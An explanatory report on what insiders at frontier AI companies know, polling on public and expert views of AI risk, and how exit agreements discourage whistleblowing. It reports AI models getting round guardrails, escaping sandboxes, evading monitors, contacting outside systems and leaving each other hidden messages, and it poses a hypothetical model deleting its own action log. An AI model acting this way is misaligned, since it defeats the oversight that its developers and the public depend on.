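# AI company insiders, public knowledge of AI risk, and whistleblowing

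## Who knows what about frontier AI, and what whistleblowing means

A few companies train the most capable AI models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Writers on AI policy call these companies frontier developers. Their staff test each new model, often use it for months before anyone else can, and see what goes wrong. Everyone else, including the legislators who might regulate the technology, depends on what the companies choose to publish, what a few laws require them to report, and what insiders decide to disclose.

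An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or board member with non-public knowledge of a frontier developer. A whistleblower is an insider who discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. Whistleblowing matters because of what economists call information asymmetry, where one party to a decision knows relevant facts that the others lack. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests, and much of this never becomes public.

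Cigarettes are the textbook example of companies withholding evidence of risk from the public. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that outside researchers linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s and that the manufacturers' own studies confirmed the link. The manufacturers nevertheless paid for public statements stressing how uncertain the science was. American packets carried no compulsory warning until 1966, and then only a single mild line, so smokers decided whether to smoke without evidence that the manufacturers already had. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives. The AI case is also harder for outside scientists, because they could study smokers without the industry's permission but can study an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

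### What insiders can see

The largest gap concerns the models themselves. The Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources on the debates inside the two companies, and reports that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. At Anthropic there were at least three such models by the autumn of 2026. Their training finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

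Access to AI companies' internal models can change what a person concludes about the pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The internal models rule out that interpretation. A well-informed outsider and an ordinary employee could therefore have disagreed about whether AI progress was speeding up, even though the outsider was reasoning correctly from the available data.

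Insiders also see internal deployment, meaning the developer's own use of a model, often before release. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, drew up a list of what developers ought to reveal about it, which doubles as a list of what outsiders generally cannot find out:

- how much of the company's computing goes to running internal models
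- whether those models work unsteered for seconds, hours or days
- what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews
- whether anyone has checked that the models cannot fool the systems that monitor them
- which uses the company forbids, and roughly how many staff have access

These details matter for safety because companies use the models to build other models. A flawed or compromised model could corrupt its successor's training data or distort safety research before any customer uses it.

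Insiders also know about failed tests and incidents that the public does not. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes, many of them not public, in which models had got round guardrails, escaped from sandboxes (closed test environments) or tried to evade monitoring. The number is probably less alarming than it sounds, since some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour and investigators knew of no real-world harm from most of the episodes. Companies also carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, so a failure rate of a few per cent is enough to produce a total that large. Anthropic had published one such rate for its Opus 5.5 model, which tried to leave the sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where the task was impossible otherwise.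 But outsiders could not tell which of the episodes were serious.

Insiders may also know about security lapses that outsiders don't. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model got past network filters during training and contacted an outside chatbot. An alarm went off within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shut-off failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. The press reported this case that same month, but outsiders cannot know how many similar cases went unreported.

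Insiders know some things that test logs don't record. They know the launch date and whether it moved when a test went badly. They hear what their colleagues expect the next model to be able to do. Companies also make their own estimates of how fast their models are progressing. Anthropic let METR see some of these estimates, along with scores for unreleased models, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish, which ETV Bharat printed in full in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

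No single insider sees all of this. A researcher may know one model's quirks in detail but nothing about the contract that sets its release date. A safety team knows the results of the tests it ran. Executives know the budget and the competition but see mostly summaries of the test results, and board members depend largely on what executives tell them. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An executive could reply that a researcher who has read one alarming log may know little about the safeguards in place, and either side could be right.

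This fragmentation can weaken warnings, as it did at Boeing. After the Boeing whistleblower Joshua Dean died, ten more employees went public with safety concerns. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how each had seen hazards but did not know of the others, so none could give a full account and the company could dismiss them one at a time.

Insiders know more than outsiders, but their knowledge is still partial, and sometimes nobody at the company may know what its models are doing. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that the models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had been leaving each other messages since May.

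### Where a finding can stop

Suppose an engineer runs a safety test on a new model three weeks before launch. In 4 of 200 runs, the model deletes the log of its own actions. Several things have to happen before the public hears of this, and any of them might not happen.

1. The engineer has to notice, and to believe it. Four odd runs are easy to overlook, and easy to put down to a bug in the test.
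2. The safety team has to decide what the behaviour means. If the model could not finish the task without deleting the log, the team may write the result off as a product of the test, perhaps correctly.
3. Executives have to choose between a delay, a fix and a launch on schedule. The board may never hear that there was a choice.
4. An outside evaluator, if there is one, has to see the result and be free to publish it. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all opened internal models to METR for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Under the terms of that pilot, a company could withdraw without anyone outside learning of it until it had approved the release of its information, and it could redact whatever was not public. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it pushed back.
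5. Any outside body with a stake has to hear in time. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, a government agency, that OpenAI's agents had breached one of its websites.
6. The finding has to survive into the published version. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report exists in a private form, which METR read for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and in a public one. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

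A finding may stop at any of these steps for a good reason, but the public cannot tell whether it stopped because it was mistaken or because it was inconvenient.

A whistleblower gets a finding past whatever step has blocked it. A journalist who has long worked with whistleblowers wrote in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that they usually raise the matter informally more than once, and that almost all then try an official channel without success before they approach the press or legislators.

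### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Some of what a developer keeps private should stay private, and most of it is not scandalous. Training methods are expensive to develop, and competitors would copy them. Usage records and some training data contain personal information. A precise account of how to bypass a model's safeguards would help anyone trying to do so, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend that people who find such a flaw warn those able to fix it before telling everyone else. Charnock and colleagues also worry that a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) could itself use published details of the safeguards to evade them.

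McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly on safety grounds. He argued that explaining what was speeding up Anthropic's research would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risk that worried METR. The argument is serious but uncomfortable, because it would keep the public from checking the evidence that would best support an alarming conclusion. McCandlish conceded this and called it a tradeoff. METR had the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings relied on the redacted material, so readers at least knew that something was missing.

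A company can also keep information partly secret. It can give a regulator or an auditor what it will not give the public, publish a summary in place of the details, or publish after a delay. Wilson and colleagues note that a company's method of testing may be a trade secret, while the result, such as a finding that the model poses a substantial risk, need not be. This distinction matters for whistleblowers. The engineer with the deleted logs, for example, could report those four runs without revealing anything about how the company built the model.

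### What counts as whistleblowing

Wilson and colleagues divide the recipients of a disclosure into three groups: the employer, a government body, and the public, which usually means the press. An engineer who takes a concern to the board is therefore a whistleblower, as is one who calls a reporter. An academic who criticises a company from published documents is not, because they have no inside knowledge to disclose. Neither is an employee who sells a training method to a rival. The definition does not depend on motive. Companies sometimes object that a supposed whistleblower is only a disgruntled employee, but a resentful person can still hand over a genuine document.

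*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026), which examines past cases to help policymakers design a reporting programme for AI, found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers were employees of the organisation at fault. This is roughly what one would expect if whistleblowing is most useful where outsiders can see least. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point, using corporate wrongdoing as its example.

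Insiders may disclose very different kinds of information. One kind is evidence that the company broke the law. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and send summaries to the state, so an employee who knew that the company had never made the assessment would be reporting a violation. Another kind is evidence that the company broke its own promises. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will test models and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. A company that skipped its own procedure before a release might break such a promise without breaking any law. In both cases, whoever receives the report can compare the company's conduct with a written rule, without having to judge how dangerous AI is.

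In the remaining case, the company has broken no law or promise, but the insider still thinks its conduct is dangerous. This case is hard, and it is common with AI. Thirteen current and former staff of frontier companies wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California and others have since passed legislation, but the law still covers only part of what insiders fear. Policy analyst Iskander Haykel gave *Transformer* the example of AI systems that become dangerously persuasive, which would fit poorly even under a law that protected reports about public health.

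Besides the legal difficulty, an insider with no rule to point to is asking others to accept a judgement about risk. Experts disagree on the question, colleagues with the same access may have reached the opposite view, and the employer can disagree in good faith. The harm has usually not happened yet, so there is no victim or damage to inspect, and the best evidence may be a confidential test result. Even so, a protection that excluded all warnings of this kind would miss the ones that prompted people to ask for protection. But if it covered every employee who felt uneasy, executives would have some grounds for their fear that staff could release trade secrets at will.

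### Facts and forecasts

A disclosure can also contain both factual claims and forecasts, which need different checks. Someone with access to the records can determine whether the claim "The model deleted its log in 4 runs out of 200" is true. "Models like this will escape our control within two years" is a forecast that no one can verify from today's records. The insider's access makes the forecast better informed, but it could still be wrong.

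Insiders' warnings tend to mix reports of what has happened with predictions. Sources told Mills that the newest internal models had proved difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what comes next. Among the insiders in Mills's account, some thought the control problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

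People with access to a company's internal evidence can interpret it differently. METR and Anthropic both had access to Anthropic's internal evidence, and they agreed that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Forecasts still have value. As Bommasani and colleagues remark, nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. What a company's staff forecast is also a fact about the company. From the 1960s to the 1980s, energy companies modelled the effect of fossil fuels on the climate. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with an accuracy of 63 to 83%, while the firm told the public that such projections were speculative. Warming was still a forecast then, but an employee could have used a memo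 to prove that the company's own scientists expected it.

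## What company staff and the public believe about AI risk

In one September 2026 poll, 63% of Americans said that AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The information gap is often described as staff at AI companies seeing a danger that the public does not, which is wrong if it means that the public is calm. It is hard to tell whether staff are frightened, because nobody has published a survey of a representative sample of them.

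Company staff and the public could differ in how worried they are about AI risk, how much they know in detail, how soon they expect serious trouble, and what they want done about it. There is solid evidence only for a gap in detailed knowledge. There is no sign that the public is less worried, and it may well want a more cautious response than staff do.

### How worried the public is

Pollsters asked Americans about grave harm from AI at least five times between October 2025 and September 2026. The share expressing alarm ranged from 27% to 73%.

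- From 23 to 27 October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely various predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future". One prediction was "AI will destroy humanity". The results in Yahoo/YouGov (2025) show 20% calling it very likely and 34% somewhat likely, which comes to 53% after rounding.
- From 29 May to 3 June 2026, the American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters. Of these, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, according to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*.
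- From 13 to 15 September 2026, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the answers: 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% "moderate", or 63% in all.
- Over four days ending on 20 September 2026, Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,277 adults about the companies. Some 73% worried that AI firms had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports.
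- On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University released a national poll of adults on whether future AI systems could threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% together.

In date order, the figures are 53%, 27%, 63%, 73% and 73%. The drop by half over the winter and the near-tripling by the autumn need not mean that fear of AI changed that way, because the pollsters measured different things. Yahoo asked about likelihood without giving an end date, and its results list no "not sure" answers, so some undecided people may have chosen "somewhat likely". Politico asked about the size of a risk, and its total falls from 63% to 37% without the people who chose "moderate". Quinnipiac asked about concern, and a person can reasonably be very concerned about a 2% chance of extinction while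 calling it unlikely. The Reuters/Ipsos figure could include people who fear mass layoffs and have never thought about extinction.

Some of these opinions are also probably weakly held. In the Yahoo survey, 61% thought AI would likely never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it would likely become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. At least 24% must have thought both likely. The two predictions don't strictly contradict each other, but few people who had thought hard about the subject would expect both.

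Small changes in wording can also affect poll results. In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In March 2026 YouGov asked the same question about "a technology" instead of AI, and the figure was 41%. Anyone concerned about AI should also be concerned about "a technology", since AI is one. Either concern fell over those three years or the vaguer wording prompted less of it, and these two results aren't enough to tell which.

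Americans have grown more concerned about AI over five years, but there is little evidence that the September warnings from AI staff caused a jump. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when the Pew Research Center asked the same question repeatedly, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% by mid-2026. Changes over shorter periods are small. The share telling Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which is within the margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, even though the Hugging Face break-in and a wave of warnings from AI staff had come in between.

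People in other countries gave similar answers to Americans. Public First asked Politico's questions of more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France on the same days. In each of the six countries, including the United States, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). On average, 12% thought destruction almost certain, compared with 17% in the United States.

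The public may not fear the same thing as the staff who speak out. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Insiders' best-known warnings have mostly been about AI that escapes control.

### Whether experts worry more

The longest-running evidence on expert opinion comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The group asks them how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey method against common objections. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part in the 2023 round and that the median answer to this question was 5%. By December 2024 the median had risen to 10% and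 the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

It is unclear whether this makes researchers more or less worried than the public, because numbers and adjectives do not convert reliably into each other. A researcher who thinks the chance is 10% would probably choose "not very likely" in Yahoo's survey and be counted among the unworried 47%. On Politico's scale, the same researcher might choose "moderate" or even "significant" and be counted among the worried 63%.

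*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard University to estimate the existential risk from AI, using a question adapted from the 2023 researcher survey. Before the event began, the median answer fell in the 40–60% band, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The study attributes the difference to several causes. People who attend a talk on existential risk are likely to be interested in it already, the question had an extra parenthesis about "unimpeded" development, respondents chose from bands instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for two more years. The result is therefore weak evidence about the general public, but it shows how far a self-selected group's median can differ from that of a larger and broader sample.

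In polls that asked both groups the same question, insiders, loosely defined, were not more alarmed than the public. In YouGov's March 2026 survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry feared that a technology would end the human race, against 41% of all Americans. Hardly any of those technology workers can have worked at a frontier developer, though. In a Pew study published in 2025, 15% of AI experts were more concerned than excited about AI, against 51% of the public. Both questions were about general feelings, so a small group of specialists with access to unreleased models could still be far more worried than anyone else.

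National security professionals are another informed group, and they have less of a stake in the companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of them in which 40% gave at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. A third expected that within ten years AI would operate beyond human control, with no way of regaining it. The survey closed before the summer's incidents, which its lead author thinks would have changed the answers.

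### What is known about staff opinion

None of these surveys measures what frontier staff think. AI Impacts comes closest, since it invited everyone it could reach who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It sent 19,874 invitations, got 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. But AI Impacts believes that researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in these venues.

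The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has been running an anonymous survey open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Coventry University's ethics board has approved the survey. AIWI has promised a report but has not yet released results. The report will be useful, but probably not for comparing levels of fear, because the questions cover whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops them from speaking, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist.

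The survey also shows how hard it is to study this population. AIWI promises respondents that they need not name their employer, so it screens for impostors using trivia that only someone inside these organisations would know and checks for inconsistent answers. Staff decide for themselves whether to respond. A representative survey would need a random sample from complete staff lists, which the companies hold, and a guarantee that no employer could see who had answered what.

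The evidence on what staff believe comes from signatures, interviews and individual statements rather than a survey. The largest collection of signatures is on *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier companies. Turning that count into a percentage would require knowing how many people saw the statement and declined to sign. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their jobs, found the request too weak, or never received the email. Those who did sign may hold a wide range of beliefs, since someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% might still want governments to be able to slow AI development.

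Interviews reveal more about each person's reasoning but less about how many people share it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, filmed 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had released 12 when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* appeared. Palisade says the sample is not representative. It approached people through its own contacts, and safety teams are over-represented. People with something to say were also more likely to agree, and an engineer who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to record a long interview about it.

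Even within this group, estimates differ considerably. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, and considers even 10% an absurdly high risk. Their colleague Mary Phuong tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her salary. Executives' figures are also hard to compare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, and Elon Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at up to 20%, according to Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. Amodei's phrase could cover many disasters short of extinction, so his higher figure may not mean he is more pessimistic.

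Some insiders make claims about their colleagues' beliefs as well as their own. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the people building AI think it could wipe out humanity before the end of the decade. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that staff still at the company publicly endorsed his warning. Their support shows that Coxon was not alone, but it would take a survey to find out what share of the people building AI agree.

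### What the public knows

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That is high for a technology story, but people can follow a headline without knowing what specific models did.

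People rate their own knowledge of AI more modestly, and their ratings have not risen as attention to AI has grown. The trend tables in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show that in March 2026, 14% of adults said they knew a great deal about AI, 31% a good amount, 34% just some and 19% hardly anything. The figures from April 2025 were almost the same.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 US adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025 and scored their answers. Slightly under half correctly assessed whether AI systems can deceive people, and fewer correctly assessed whether the systems can act to avoid being shut down. Three in five scored in the middle band for overall knowledge. These two behaviours trouble safety researchers most, and developers had already published test results on both. If half the public doesn't know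 about published results, it is very unlikely to know what is in a company's internal incident log.

In the Institute's survey, people who scored high on the knowledge test were even more likely than others to see the risks of superhuman AI as a good reason not to develop it. The Institute wrote the test and wants this conclusion, so the result needs to be repeated by someone neutral. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that fear of AI comes mainly from ignorance.

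Public concern about AI rests on little detail. People can want a slowdown without knowing that a shut-off failed in a training run or that a developer is using its newest models internally. They cannot judge from general concern whether one company is more careful than another, or whether a particular safeguard works. An insider's disclosure could change outsiders' minds on those questions.

### How soon

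Insiders who speak out tend to give short timelines. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of human extinction within ten years. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

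Outside experts have generally given later dates, though these have moved earlier over time. AI Impacts asks them when there will be a 50% chance of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. When the group asked instead about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why such similar questions gave dates 56 years apart, and the gap is a good reason not to rely on any single year. The national security professionals' median best guess for artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work) was 2032.

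Some of the apparent gap between staff and other experts comes from when each group spoke. The AI Impacts researchers answered in December 2024, and the insiders quoted here spoke in September 2026, after almost two years of fast progress. Researchers' more recent timelines look shorter. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews of 103 people who had published on AI. In that poll, 22% thought that artificial general intelligence already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. A small online poll is weak evidence, but it suggests that staff timelines may be closer to those of other researchers than the older survey implies.

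There is almost no comparable data on the public's timelines. Yahoo asked about "some point in the future" and Politico gave no year, so someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 2029 would have given the same answer as someone who expects it in 2150. Differences in expected timing might explain why 27% of voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of all voters, 25% thought extinction likely and did not rank AI as a priority. Jain concludes that people don't care, but they may also think extinction is a long way off, or that they can do nothing about it. In Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters that he had no way to control where AI was going.

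### What each side wants done

In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans said that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that another 31% preferred to continue for the benefits and 22% did not know. Kamala Harris's 2024 voters favoured a pause by 58% to 28%, and Donald Trump's by 44% to 40%. Across the six countries, support for a pause ranged from 45% to 51%.

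Most people don't choose a pause when they have a milder option. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September 2026, most wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it. Many of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen "slow down" if they could. Slowing down has wide support however pollsters word the question. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called it a good thing and 13% a bad thing, and in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly.

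Researchers seem more hesitant than the public to slow AI development. In the Cybernews poll, just under 40% of researchers wanted to slow the most advanced systems, and almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The comparison is rough because the sample was small and the questions were worded differently, but it is consistent with Pew's finding that experts were more optimistic than the public.

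*Pacing the Frontier* is also milder than what much of the public says it wants. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research, so that slowing down becomes possible, but it does not call for a slowdown now. Some signatories might want a slowdown now and have settled for a text that more colleagues would accept.

By mid-September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development, which brought them closer to public opinion on the pace of AI. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Only 24% of Quinnipiac's respondents had some or a lot of trust in AI leaders, and 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

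Staff who agree that the danger is serious disagree about what to do about it. Nanda says he would leave Google DeepMind if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Irving rejects the argument, common among executives, that no company can slow down unless its rivals do. He thinks the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and that any of them could stop on its own.

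## What keeps staff silent: contracts, shares and dismissals

The staff who argue about AI risk in public felt able to speak, but others have had strong reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over their dealings with outsiders. Contracts and the threat of dismissal deter people more when they have more to lose, and staff at these companies can stand to lose most of what they own.

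### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to them, which they earn in instalments. People who leave a company normally keep the equity they have already earned, called vested equity. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees could lose theirs if they refused to sign exit papers within 60 days. The papers included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The promise had no end date, and those who signed could not tell others that it existed.

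OpenAI also had power over former staff because its shares did not trade on a stock exchange. People could sell only in tender offers, which are sales to investors arranged by the company, and OpenAI decided who could take part. Someone it excluded might own shares worth millions on paper but be unable to sell them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the agreement. AIWI puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, Kokotajlo wrote that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, and had given up the equity to stay free to criticise the company. People who had signed could not openly describe the agreement without breaking it, so the public was likely to hear of it only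 from a leak or from someone who had turned the money down.

AIWI repeats an estimate from the online forum LessWrong that the terms had bound more than 500 former employees for life, and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. The number free to speak could be much higher, since people released quietly have little reason to announce it.

OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's first article. It first said that, from then on, it would not take equity from people who refused to sign. When Piper asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Several former employees told Piper that it would be a big change. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published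 company documents that bore his signature and gave the company the power to cancel equity. The signature does not prove that he knew about the clause, since executives sometimes sign papers without reading them closely. On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to criticise it, except where the promise had been mutual.

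Kokotajlo therefore accepted a loss that OpenAI says it never imposed on anyone. But the threat could still work, because an employee deciding whether to sign in 2023 had only the text of the documents to go on and couldn't know whether the company would enforce them.

The withdrawal was less clear about tender offers. In July 2024 five senators, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, asked OpenAI to describe its reporting channels and its policies against retaliation. They also asked it to drop any other terms it could use against critics, such as exclusion from tender offers. OpenAI answered that it had never cancelled vested equity and had updated its documents, but it did not address tender offers. CNBC had reported a few weeks earlier that OpenAI would let current and former staff sell shares on equal terms, so the company may already have fixed the problem without making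 a commitment to the senators.

### The complaint to the SEC

That same month, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. The Washington Post obtained their letter and reported on it on 13 July. They objected to the agreements that the company had asked staff to sign, and alleged that:

- the non-disparagement terms made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC
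- staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- staff had to waive the payments that the government offers to whistleblowers whose information leads to a penalty

An SEC rule forbids impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also covers private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made departing staff waive whistleblower payments. A fine of that size would be trivial for OpenAI. The whistleblowers also asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over all its agreements and tell all past and present employees that they were free to report. These steps would probably have mattered more than a fine.

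OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures (reports that employers cannot legally punish them for). It also said it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

The complaint led to questions from Congress but to no publicly known penalty. The SEC rarely discusses its investigations, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show whether it looked into the complaint. Senator Chuck Grassley, whose office had passed the letter to the Post, asked OpenAI for copies of its agreements and later introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan also wrote to Altman that summer.

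Even a complete victory at the SEC would have had a narrow effect, because the rule protects only reports to the SEC about possible violations of securities law. An engineer who wanted to report that a model had deleted its own logs would have needed to show that the company had misled investors about it. The rule would not have protected an engineer who told a newspaper instead.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

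Meta did enforce a promise of this kind. Sarah Wynn-Williams was a director of public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company dismissed her in 2017. Her severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir in which she accused executives of sexual harassment and of courting the Chinese government. Meta took her to arbitration, a private process in which a paid, neutral third party decides a dispute instead of a court.

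Within two days of publication, an emergency arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and disparaging Meta. The arbitrator found that Meta would probably win its contract claim, but did not rule on whether the book was true. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations, and said it had dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

The order did not bind Wynn-Williams's publisher, and her book became a bestseller. She testified to a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. That September the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta answered that she had not had to pay anything so far.

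Wynn-Williams did not train AI models, but her case is relevant to Meta's AI staff. Her non-disparagement clause still had force almost eight years after she left. Meta's enforcement of it did not keep her account from readers, but it left her with a legal fight and possible debts. An insider with such a clause can't assume that a company will stop enforcing it just because the information is already public.

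### What speaking out can cost

A simple formula shows how these pressures combine:

Expected cost = chance of retaliation × loss × (1 − share recovered)

The loss is what the employee forfeits if the company retaliates, and the share recovered is the fraction of that loss the employee later gets back through a court or settlement. Suppose an employee has $2 million at stake, as Kokotajlo did. The other figures are hypothetical. With no legal protection, the employee expects a 50% chance of retaliation and no recovery, so the expected cost is 0.5 × $2 million = $1 million. With good protection, the employee expects a 10% chance of retaliation and recovery of half the loss, so the expected cost is 0.1 × $2 million × 0.5 = $100,000.

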